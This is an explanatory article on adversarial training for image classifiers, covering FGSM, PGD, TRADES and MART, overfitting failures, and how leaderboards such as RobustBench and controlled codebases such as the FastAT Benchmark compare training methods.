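# Common codebases for comparing adversarial training methods, and what the comparisons have shown

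## What is adversarial training, and what makes one version better than another?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each input to make the model's answer as wrong as it can, and the model learns from the altered input. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It is now among the leading defences against deliberately altered inputs. Its dozens of versions differ in how they alter the inputs, the loss they minimise and the computing time they need. The papers that propose these versions are a poor guide to which is best, so several groups have re-run many of them in one shared codebase. Understanding their results requires knowing the objective that the versions share, the main algorithms and the ways of scoring a finished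 model.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported such examples in neural networks in 2013. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced a fast way to produce them. They changed each pixel of images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a neural network then misclassified 89.4% of the test images. After adversarial training, the same kind of network misclassified 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size had almost no effect (error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise), because random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker's changes all push the model's output in the same direction.

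Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can compute gradients from the model's weights, which a black-box attacker doesn't know. The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum size of the change, and it is meaningful only with a norm, which defines how size is measured. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values, and it allows the attacker to concentrate the whole change in one spot.

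*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses common values of both budgets for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The L-infinity budget is 8/255, or eight of the 256 brightness levels, and the L2 budget is 128/255. Each budget allows some changes that the other forbids. Shifting all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity budget, but the change has a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. The L2 budget allows a single number to change by up to 128/255, which is sixteen times the L-infinity limit.

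Suppose a classifier takes two inputs, computes the score 2x₁ − x₂, and answers "yes" when the score is positive. The input (0.4, 0.3) scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the answer is "yes". An attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε can change each input by at most ε. The most harmful change is to lower x₁ by ε and raise x₂ by ε, which reduces the score by 2ε + ε = 3ε. With ε = 0.1 the score falls to 0.2 and the answer is still "yes", but with ε = 0.2 it falls to −0.1 and the answer changes to "no".

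The 3 is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the same rule holds for every linear model. Since that sum grows with the number of inputs, thousands of invisible pixel changes can add up to a large change in the output. Under an L2 budget, the score in the example can fall by at most √5 × ε, or about 2.24ε. At ε = 0.2 it stays just above zero and the classification doesn't change, so whether this classifier is "robust at 0.2" depends on the norm.

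### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, and nearly all later versions start from it:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the input, and S for the set of changes that the threat model allows. L is the loss, which is high when the model does badly, and E is the average over the data. In the inner problem, the maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed change that gives the highest loss while the weights stay fixed. In the outer problem, the trainer adjusts the weights to lower the average of those worst losses.

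If the loss were small for every allowed change, no allowed attack could succeed. But nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues started an attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar heights. They took this as evidence that attacks using only gradients will seldom do much better. This is decent evidence, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist.

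For the outer problem, the trainer computes the gradient of the loss at the altered input and updates the weights as usual. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the inner solution is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

### One training step, and what it costs

The recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which answers the inner problem in one step:

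δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether raising its value would raise or lower the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction. For a linear classifier this is exactly the worst change. Take the example above with ε = 0.2, "yes" as the correct answer, the usual logistic loss log(1 + e^(−score)) and a learning rate of 1. One step of FGSM training goes as follows:

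1. Run the model on (0.4, 0.3) and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its signs are (−, +).
2. Move the input by 0.2 in those directions, to (0.2, 0.5), where the score is −0.1.
3. Run the model on the altered input and compute the gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights, which go from (2, −1) to about (2.10, −0.74).

After the update, the worst score within the budget rises from −0.1 to 0.05, so no perturbation of size up to ε = 0.2 can now make the answer wrong. An ordinary training step on the unaltered input would have produced weights of about (2.15, −0.89) and a worst score of −0.01, so some perturbation within the budget would still make the answer wrong. Both steps raise the score of the original input, but the adversarial step also reduces the sum of the weights' absolute values from 3 to 2.84, while the ordinary step increases it to 3.04.

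In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one long step can overshoot the worst point. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several shorter steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips any pixel that has strayed outside the budget:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε)

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made each adversarial example by starting at a random point within a budget of 8/255 and taking seven steps of 2/255. Training on these examples is called PGD-AT, the standard multi-step baseline.

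The extra steps require more computation. A gradient pass is one run of the network forward and then backward. Ordinary training needs one pass per batch of images. FGSM training needs two, one for the attack and one for the weights. PGD-AT with N steps needs N + 1, which makes eight passes for a seven-step attack and eleven for PGD-10, the ten-step version. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) likewise equates the computation for one epoch of FGSM training (one run through the dataset) with that for two ordinary epochs. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), training the same network on CIFAR-10 for the same number of epochs took 1,996 seconds with FGSM and 6,954 seconds with PGD-AT. Fast adversarial training is the family of variants designed to keep the robustness of PGD-AT with less computation, mostly by making each training example with a single gradient step.

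### What TRADES and MART change

Two widely used variants keep the multi-step attack and alter the loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, set the formulas side by side:

- PGD-AT: CE(p(x + δ), y)
- TRADES: CE(p(x), y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))
- MART: CE(p(x + δ), y) + λ · (1 − p(y|x)) · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

CE is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. p(x) is the list of probabilities the model assigns to the classes, and p(y|x) is the probability it assigns to the correct class. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two such lists are, and λ is the weight given to that distance.

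TRADES thus has two separate training goals, correct answers on the original inputs and stable answers under attack. Its attack therefore looks for the δ that moves the model's probabilities furthest from their original values. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) justifies this approach by splitting the robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong even without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the line where its answer changes.

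A toy example in the TRADES paper shows that the two parts can conflict. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε, with the correct label alternating from strip to strip. A classifier that follows the strips makes no natural errors, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%, lower than that of the accurate classifier. TRADES users set λ to choose a point between these extremes.

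MART trains on the altered input, as PGD-AT does, and adds the stability term, multiplied for each example by 1 − p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the correct class of the unaltered image. This factor is 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and 0.8 when it is 0.2. The stability term therefore has the most weight for images that the model gets wrong or barely gets right.

### Scoring a finished model

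Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack alters them within a stated threat model. One version of adversarial training is clearly better than another if it yields higher robust accuracy against the same strong attack without lowering clean accuracy or requiring more compute. Often a version improves one of these measures but worsens another, so which version is better depends on what the user needs.

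The words "after a stated attack" matter a good deal. True robustness is the share of inputs for which no allowed change produces a wrong answer. An attack tries a handful of changes out of an astronomical number. When it succeeds, it has proved the model vulnerable on that input; when it fails, a harmful change may still exist that it did not find. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate of true robustness. (Certified accuracy comes from the other side: it counts only the inputs for which a verifier proves that no allowed change works.)

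Mądry and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 network, which had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against increasingly strong attacks. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

A weak attack overstates the robustness of some methods more than others, which can distort comparisons between them. *PRBench* includes the following results for three methods used to train ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune.

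| Method | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-10 | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 83.83% | 50.86% | 46.34% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 54.09% | 48.99% |
| MART | 82.26% | 54.83% | 46.94% |

MART ranks first under PGD-10, but its score is almost eight points lower under AutoAttack, where it ranks below TRADES and barely above plain PGD-AT. The PGD-10 results alone would have supported a claim that MART improves on TRADES.

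### Two kinds of overfitting

Robust accuracy also depends on when training stops, because robustness on test data can decline while robustness on the training data keeps improving. This is called robust overfitting. In the main CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, the error rate under a ten-step PGD attack fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, it rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5%. The same decline in robustness appeared with L2 budgets and with TRADES. Saving an earlier checkpoint avoids most of this decline, but the result then depends on which checkpoint is chosen. On CIFAR-10, the best and final checkpoints differed by 8.2 points, about three times the gap between PGD-AT and TRADES in the AutoAttack column above.

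Catastrophic overfitting is a different and far more abrupt failure, chiefly of single-step training. Robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly collapses, often within one epoch, and clean accuracy doesn't reveal the collapse. Wong and colleagues, who named it, trained a network with plain FGSM that reached 85.18% clean accuracy but 0.00% robust accuracy against a strong PGD attack. Starting each FGSM step from a random point within the budget raised robust accuracy to 44.01%. Lengthening the step from 8/255 to 10/255 raised it further to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 returned it to 0.00%.

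The collapsed model looks excellent when tested only with FGSM. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy under FGSM rises sharply during the collapse and can even exceed clean accuracy. When one such model was tested with FGSM steps of many sizes, it held up well at 6/255 but failed at 2/255, a smaller change in the same direction. The model had learned the right answers at about the distance its training attack moved the input, but its decision boundary had bent between the original input and that point.

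Researchers still disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suspected that it exposes the model to more varied examples. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) concluded that it helps mainly by making the average change shorter, rather than by adding variety, because FGSM's straight-line approximation of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances. They also found that the random start stops working at larger budgets. Teymourian and colleagues have since argued again that variety matters, and blame attacks of fixed size and direction. All three groups agree that the single-step approximation breaks down as the loss surface becomes sharply curved.

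### Toolboxes, leaderboards and controlled benchmarks

Three kinds of shared software have similar names, but only one compares training methods. A toolbox is a library of attacks and defences that researchers can use in their own experiments. In CleverHans, an early example, a user passes a value for ε to attacks.fgsm() and gets back altered inputs (*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, 2016). A toolbox can keep research groups from writing slightly different versions of FGSM, but it doesn't rank methods.

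A leaderboard ranks finished models on a common test, regardless of how they were trained. The best known is RobustBench, which scores submitted models with AutoAttack. Users can see which available model held up best under that test. But the entries differ in architecture, training schedule and training data, so a model's high rank is only weak evidence that its training method is better.

A controlled benchmark retrains every method under the same stated conditions. Pan and Yao rewrote more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained each for 100 epochs with no outside data, using the same network for every method on a given dataset. Projects' own labels are not a reliable guide to which of them are controlled benchmarks. *PRBench* calls its list of 229 models a leaderboard, but it is a controlled benchmark by this definition, because its team trained those models to compare the methods.

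## Why do published scores and leaderboard ranks not show which training method is better?

A paper that proposes a new version of adversarial training normally includes a table in which it beats the older ones. In 2020, two groups found that much of the advantage in such tables came from ordinary training details unrelated to the new algorithms.

### Early stopping and the lead of TRADES

The best-known case is TRADES, whose paper reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Researchers generally took this as a substantial advance on PGD-AT. Rice and colleagues trained plain PGD-AT on the same network, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the standard width (WRN-28-10). They kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error and attacked it with twenty-step PGD, the attack used in the TRADES paper. The error was 42.3%, slightly lower than the TRADES figure. They concluded that early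 stopping alone could match the gains of almost all recent algorithms.

TRADES relied on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues ran its public code to the end of a standard schedule, robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the last. Researchers had therefore been comparing an early-stopped TRADES model with PGD-AT models trained well past their best point.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score can leak information about the test set, but the leak was tiny when Rice and colleagues measured it on a version of ResNet-18. The checkpoint chosen on the test set had a robust error of 46.7%, compared with 46.9% for one chosen on 1,000 images set aside from the training set.

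They also tried common methods for reducing overfitting, such as penalizing large weights, masking out part of each image, and blending pairs of images. When training ran to the end, none of these did better than early stopping. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which lowered the robust error to 40.2%.

### How far ordinary settings move the score

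Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, noticed that early stopping could not be the whole explanation. The TRADES code already stopped one epoch after its learning-rate cut, and the PGD-AT models of Rice and colleagues were much more robust than the original ones of Mądry and colleagues even without early stopping. So Pang and colleagues went through the code behind 21 methods and tabulated the settings each had used on CIFAR-10:

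- Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every update, was 0.0001 in four of them, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight.
- Training lasted anywhere from 30 to 300 epochs.
- Batch sizes, the number of images per update, ran from 32 to 256.
- Only two of the 21 stopped training early.

They then trained PGD-AT repeatedly, changing one setting at a time. The table gives some of the results. WRN-34-10 is a Wide ResNet with 34 layers.

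| Change of setting | Network | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 | WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack | 52.19% → 46.43% |
| Batch size from 128 to 512, same learning rate | WRN-34-10 | PGD-10 | 56.60% → 50.17% |
| Optimiser from SGD with momentum to AdamW | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.51% → 42.39% |
| Training attack halted soon after it succeeds | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.51% → 46.04% |
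| Label smoothing from 0 to 0.3 | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.51% → 49.24% |
| Learning rate raised gradually over 15 epochs | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.51% → 48.12% |

(The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Label smoothing trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class.)

Weight decay is the most troubling entry because clean accuracy doesn't reveal its effect. Clean accuracy stayed between 85.87% and 86.14% for all three common values, while accuracy under PGD-10 varied by more than seven points. The batch-size effect mostly disappears if the learning rate grows in proportion to the batch, which brings the score back to 55.49%. Halting the training attack early raises clean accuracy by four points and barely changes PGD-10 accuracy, but it lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by about two and a half points, a loss that a tester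 using only PGD-10 would miss.

Settings like these can reverse a ranking. On WRN-34-10, PGD-AT with the weight decay of Rice and colleagues (0.0005) had 52.19% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. TRADES had 51.54% with its original settings, which include a weight decay of 0.0002. TRADES reached 53.80%, 1.6 points above PGD-AT, when Pang and colleagues raised its weight decay to 0.0005.

This qualifies the conclusion of Rice and colleagues. Their PGD-AT models benefited from a better weight decay as well as early stopping, and TRADES keeps a modest lead when it has both too. That lead is much smaller than the effect of weight decay, a setting few readers would think to check. Pang and colleagues warned that their findings may not carry over to other datasets, and the exact numbers probably don't.

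### What RobustBench repaired

Another problem is that many published scores were too high because they came from weak attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced the *RobustBench* leaderboard to correct this. It has separate rankings for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes) and ImageNet, each with a fixed perturbation budget. For CIFAR-10 in the L-infinity norm, the budget is the usual 8/255.

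Every model faces AutoAttack, whose four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to turn. No fixed test can cope with every defence, so the organisers accept only models that meet three restrictions:

- The model's output must respond smoothly enough to its input to give non-zero gradients. A model that rounds its inputs to a few levels can have a gradient of zero, which leaves a gradient attack without a direction to follow even though harmful changes exist.
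- The model must give the same output every time it receives the same input. Randomness makes the gradients noisy, and it blurs the meaning of robust accuracy, since the answer can change between runs.
- The model must not solve an optimisation problem while it answers. An attacker would have to compute gradients through the whole procedure, which is very expensive or impractical.

According to Croce and colleagues, defences that break these restrictions often make gradient attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. But the restrictions also exclude any good defence that breaks them. Croce and colleagues acknowledged this bias and offered to lift the restrictions once there is a reliable standard test for such models.

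A new entry also needs a public paper and the trained weights, so that the organisers can run the attack themselves. They list a model without weights only temporarily and label its score as unverified.

AutoAttack can still fail, and the organisers added a warning after one such failure. Three of its four attacks use gradients, while the last, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs. It has less information, so it should find little that the others missed. If it lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points, the software prints a warning because the gradients are probably misleading.

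Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy for their model. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, with Square Attack accounting for more than ten points of the drop. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. Because of cases like this, the RobustBench leaderboard lists the best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure any attack has produced, next to the AutoAttack score. RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit attacks designed for a particular model, partly to stop researchers from building defences that only work against AutoAttack.

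The project also has a Model Zoo, a collection of more than 80 trained models that a user can load with two lines of code. Before it existed, even models with public weights took time to compare, because they differed in small architectural details and in how they scaled their inputs.

All this did much to correct overstated claims. A copy of the RobustBench CIFAR-10 table from about late 2020 includes four proposed defences with robust accuracy below 2%, compared with 0.00% for a model with no defence.

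### What a rank leaves open

RobustBench standardises the test but not the training, and the late-2020 table shows what this does to a comparison of methods. Four of its entries come from only two methods:

| Rank | Method | Trained by | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | TRADES | Pang and colleagues | WRN-34-20 | 54.39% |
| 17 | PGD-AT | Rice and colleagues | WRN-34-20 | 53.42% |
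| 19 | TRADES | its original team | WRN-34-10 | 53.08% |
| 29 | PGD-AT | Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 44.04% |

TRADES scores higher than PGD-AT in one comparison and lower in another, and the two PGD-AT models are more than nine points apart. Either method can therefore look better, depending on which models are compared.

Leaderboard users can search by network, but comparing models with the same network still doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Of the two WRN-34-10 models in this table, TRADES leads PGD-AT by nine points. When Pang and colleagues trained both methods on that network with the same weight decay, the lead was about two points (2.2 at a weight decay of 0.0002 and 1.6 at 0.0005). A small part of the discrepancy may come from the test, since the leaderboard's TRADES model was tested with a budget of 0.031, slightly below 8/255. Most of it must come from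 how the models were trained.

Extra data distorts the ranks even more. The five highest entries in the late-2020 table all used images from outside CIFAR-10. The leading models listed in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) include two from one research group that use the same very large network, WRN-70-16. The model trained on CIFAR-10 alone had 57.14% robust accuracy, and the one trained with extra data had 65.87%, almost nine points more. The same group's much smaller WRN-34-20 reached 56.82% without extra data, so the larger network added only about a third of a point here.

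### The current leaders

On 2 April 2026, a WRN-94-16 ranked first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (ICML 2024), which studies how robustness grows with model size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. They trained the model with 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images.

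The second-place entry is a modification of an existing model, not a new training method. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added an operator called MeanSparse to the Bartoldson model. It removes small variations of the network's internal features around their average, on the idea that these variations matter little to ordinary accuracy but carry much of an attacker's perturbation. The modified model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack that replaces the operator with a smoother one when computing gradients reduced the score to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified model.

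The same thing happened on CIFAR-100. The RobustBench table of 3 April 2026 has a model trained with 50 million synthetic images in first place at 42.66%, while a MeanSparse version of it fell from 44.78% to 42.25% under the stronger attack. The column for the best known accuracy therefore corrected the ranking. But the top two CIFAR-10 entries show only that one team trained a very large model on a very large dataset, which doesn't tell a reader which training method is best.

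These entries are also fairly old for a field that publishes so much. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked RobustBench's code in August 2025, the last change was from 31 March. Stronger models may exist that nobody has submitted.

### Do synthetic images inflate the scores?

Synthetic images come from a generative model, usually a diffusion model, which learns from real images to turn random noise into similar new images. Training on them has greatly raised leaderboard scores. In late 2020, the best model without extra data had 57.14% robust accuracy. By March 2021, a model trained with one million synthetic images had reached 64.58%, according to the leaderboard excerpt in Croce and colleagues, and the current leader has 73.71%. These models also differ in network and training recipe, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to the synthetic images.

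Excluding models with extra data does not avoid the issue, because RobustBench lists the current leader as having used none and mentions the 300 million synthetic images in a note under the title.

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking RobustBench* that such scores overstate robustness. They claim that a huge synthetic dataset will contain near-duplicates of the test images, which give the model an "Implicit Information Advantage". They report that synthetic datasets are more similar to the test set than the original training data is, and that the test images that benefit most from synthetic data are those with the closest synthetic counterparts. They also report that training on a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the most similar 1%, can give about the same robustness as training on all of them. Two of the researchers, Chao Pan and Xin Yao, later built the FastAT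 Benchmark.

We would expect the greater similarity from the training set's size alone. Suppose one in a million CIFAR-10-like images is a near-duplicate of a given test image. A training set of 50,000 images then contains 0.05 near-duplicates of it on average, and a set of 300 million contains 300, even if all 300 million are new photographs from the original source.

The same would be true of any other test image from that source, including one nobody has taken yet. If the generator learned only from training images, it has no information about which images are in the test set. The model should therefore do just as well on a fresh test set of the same kind, so its score does not seem inflated. A model that is robust because it was trained on something close to every likely input is still robust on those inputs. It may be much less robust on images of a different kind, but a CIFAR-10 score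 is not good evidence about those for any model.

Similarity and robustness may also be linked because some synthetic images are simply better than others. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) sorted six million synthetic images into ten groups by how easily a trained network could tell them from real ones, then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 plus each group in turn. The most realistic group gave up to four points more robust accuracy than the least realistic. The measure was closeness to real images in general, not to particular test images, so realism can help without near-duplication. A realistic image is also more likely to be close to some test image, and that alone could produce part of the correlation Pan and colleagues report.

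The 1% result relied on information that the teams behind the leading models did not have, because finding the synthetic images most similar to the test set requires looking at the test set. The result is good evidence that most of a giant synthetic dataset adds little to the score on one particular test set, but weaker evidence that the score is wrong. A useful control would be to choose the 1% by similarity to a different set of real images. If training on those images gave an equally good score on the official test set, near-duplicates of the test images could not be the reason.

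The most direct check would be to attack the leading models on newly collected images. Croce and colleagues ran a similar test on earlier models and found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 correlated with robust accuracy on variants of it, but those models predate the largest synthetic datasets. Until someone repeats the test on the current leading models, the claim that their scores are inflated seems unproven.

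There is also a positive case for allowing synthetic data. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, only more data clearly improved on early stopping, and synthetic images add data without anyone having to collect or label photographs. Training a generator on the training set alone uses more computing time on the same 50,000 images, which anyone building a robust classifier is free to do. A leaderboard that excluded models trained on synthetic data would omit much of the progress since 2020.

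Synthetic data can still make a comparison of training methods misleading. If one method used 300 million more images than another, the difference in their scores is very weak evidence of which method is better, whether or not the scores are inflated.

### The argument for a common codebase

Pan and Yao describe the situation as a "crisis of comparability", which they built their controlled benchmark to address. The argument for keeping network, training settings and data the same for every method can be set out in four premises:

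1. The claim that one training method is better than another is a claim about what the method contributes when everything else is equal.
2. Other choices, such as weight decay, network and data, can change robust accuracy by more than the methods do.
3. Published results and leaderboard entries differ in those choices.
4. Readers cannot correct for the differences afterwards.

It follows that someone has to train the methods again under common conditions.

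The experiments of Pang and colleagues support the second and third premises well, at least for CIFAR-10. They also support the fourth, because the effect of a setting such as weight decay depends on the training method. Subtracting a fixed number of points from each score would therefore not correct for it. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 on WRN-34-10 improved PGD-AT by 3.5 points under AutoAttack, but improved the fast single-step method of Wong and colleagues by only 1.1. Combining several helpful settings also gave less than the sum of their separate gains.

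The conditions have to be shared in code, not just described in writing. Pang and colleagues found that TRADES and PGD-AT implementations differed in how they chose the attack's random start, and in whether batch normalisation (a layer that rescales the network's internal values) used the current batch or stored averages while adversarial examples were being made. Few papers would mention either detail. Testing code also affects the score. When Rice and colleagues used their own implementation of twenty-step PGD, the robust error of their PGD-AT model rose from 42.3% to 43.2%, with no change to the model.

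The evidence for the fourth premise is also the best objection to the conclusion. If methods respond differently to a setting, a benchmark that gives every method the same value can still favour the method that works best at that value. For example, PGD-AT would look worse relative to the single-step method at a weight decay of 0.0002 than at 0.0005, even though both comparisons would be fully controlled.

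It is probably fairer to give each method the same amount of tuning on validation images and compare their best results. This takes far more computing time, which is presumably why a shared recipe is attractive. Under-tuned baselines have caused similar problems in certified training. The argument establishes that methods need retraining in shared code, but leaves open how much their settings should be allowed to differ.

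### In defence of leaderboards

Most people who need a robust classifier want the best finished model and don't care which part of the training made it robust. A controlled benchmark can be unhelpful to them because it may exclude large networks and extra data, which are responsible for much of the highest scores. The top model in such a benchmark may be a small one with 50% robust accuracy, while RobustBench includes a model with 73.71% and lets users download many of its entries.

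Varied models also help researchers who design attacks. These researchers used to test attacks on one or two standard models, which had stopped being informative. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, for example, Croce and colleagues found that the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 points. A collection of models trained in different ways is a much better test, so the lack of uniform training is an advantage here.

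Leaderboard ranks are useful only to users whose problem resembles the benchmark. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, questioned whether a ranking on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 is a good guide for practical applications, and Croce and colleagues themselves say that a good result does not guarantee safety in deployment. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* also found that leading methods used more computation than their level of robustness required. A team with its own images and a modest budget will have to train its own model, so it needs to know which training method to use.

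## How does a common codebase hold models and training settings fixed?

A codebase that compares training methods has to separate the settings that define a method from those that every method should share. The FastAT Benchmark, which Pan and Yao released in April 2026, puts the shared settings in one configuration file, common.yaml, and the settings specific to the method under test in another, method.yaml.

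Pan and Yao rewrote the methods themselves, so every method uses the same functions to load images, build the network, train it and test it. This removes the implementation differences that Pang and colleagues had found.

### One method from start to finish

N-FGSM is an easy method to follow through the benchmark because it makes only a small change to FGSM. Before the gradient step, it adds random noise from a range wider than ε, and it adjusts the length of the step to match. The program handles it in six phases:

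1. It reads both configuration files. The settings particular to N-FGSM are the width of the noise and the length of the step.
2. It prepares the images, the network and the optimiser.
3. It selects N-FGSM from the methods in the codebase.
4. It trains the network, testing it from time to time on held-out images.
5. It attacks the finished network with PGD, AutoAttack and a supplementary test called CR Attack.
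6. It logs the results, including training time and peak memory.

Only the third phase and part of the fourth depend on the method. This sketch of a training loop, with invented names, shows which lines a new method may change:

```
for images, labels in train_loader:                      # shared
    delta = method.perturb(network, images, labels)      # method
    loss = method.loss(network, images, delta, labels)   # method
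    optimiser.zero_grad()                                # shared
    loss.backward()                                      # shared
    optimiser.step()                                     # shared
    schedule.step()                                      # shared
    averaged_network.update(network)                     # shared
```

N-FGSM replaces the line that computes delta. GradAlign, which penalises a network whose input gradients differ between neighbouring points, replaces the line that computes the loss. If a new method were also run with a different weight decay or a longer schedule, the comparison, like one between published scores, could not separate the effect of the method from the effect of those settings.

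Some methods don't fit this division neatly. Free-AT trains on the same batch several times in a row and reuses the gradients, so it has to change the training loop. As a result, an epoch of Free-AT is not the same amount of training as an epoch of N-FGSM. FGSM-PGI starts each perturbation from gradients it saved earlier in training, which requires extra storage.

### The fixed recipe

Pan and Yao train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, they use PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, to keep their results comparable with earlier work. These networks are small compared with the leading models on RobustBench, but the benchmark requires 186 runs: three per method on each dataset, with 21 methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on Tiny-ImageNet. The reported training times total about 344 hours, or two weeks on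 one GPU.

The optimiser is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. Training lasts 100 epochs with 128 images per batch. The learning rate follows a one-cycle schedule, rising to a peak and then falling almost to zero, so 0.1 is presumably the peak. These values are conventional, and 0.0005 was the best of the three common weight decays that Pang and colleagues tried with PGD-AT. All methods use the same random crops and horizontal flips, and none may use outside or synthetic images.

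Every method also uses weight averaging and label smoothing. Weight averaging has a decay rate of 0.9995: the program keeps a second copy of the weights and, after each update, sets it to 0.9995 times its old value plus 0.0005 times the current weights. An epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 383 updates, so the average mostly reflects about the last five epochs. Averaging smooths out the fluctuations of single updates and tends to reduce robust overfitting. Label smoothing is set to 0.4, which on CIFAR-10 gives the correct class a target probability of about 0.64 and each of the others 0.04.

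These techniques may help some methods more than others, although Pan and Yao argue that they give no method an advantage because every method receives them. Their tables list PGD-AT both with and without weight averaging, even though the paper says every method uses it. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, averaging raises PGD-AT's robust accuracy from 44.33% to 50.49%. The tables list no other method both ways, so they can't be used to tell whether a single-step method would also gain about six points. The averaged version of PGD-AT is the right baseline for the other methods, since they all use averaging.

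Each method runs with random seeds 0, 1 and 2, which control random choices such as the starting weights. The tables give the mean and standard deviation of the three runs. Repeating runs is particularly important for single-step training, because catastrophic overfitting can occur with one seed and not another. For one method, ELLE, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 25 points.

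Before training, Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 training images for each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. They keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on those images, which gives every method the benefit of early stopping without using the test set. The choice is a bit noisy, because an accuracy of about 50% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.6 points. PGD-10 is also a fairly weak attack. If a method works partly by making gradients misleading, this rule may select the checkpoint where the gradients are least useful to PGD-10.

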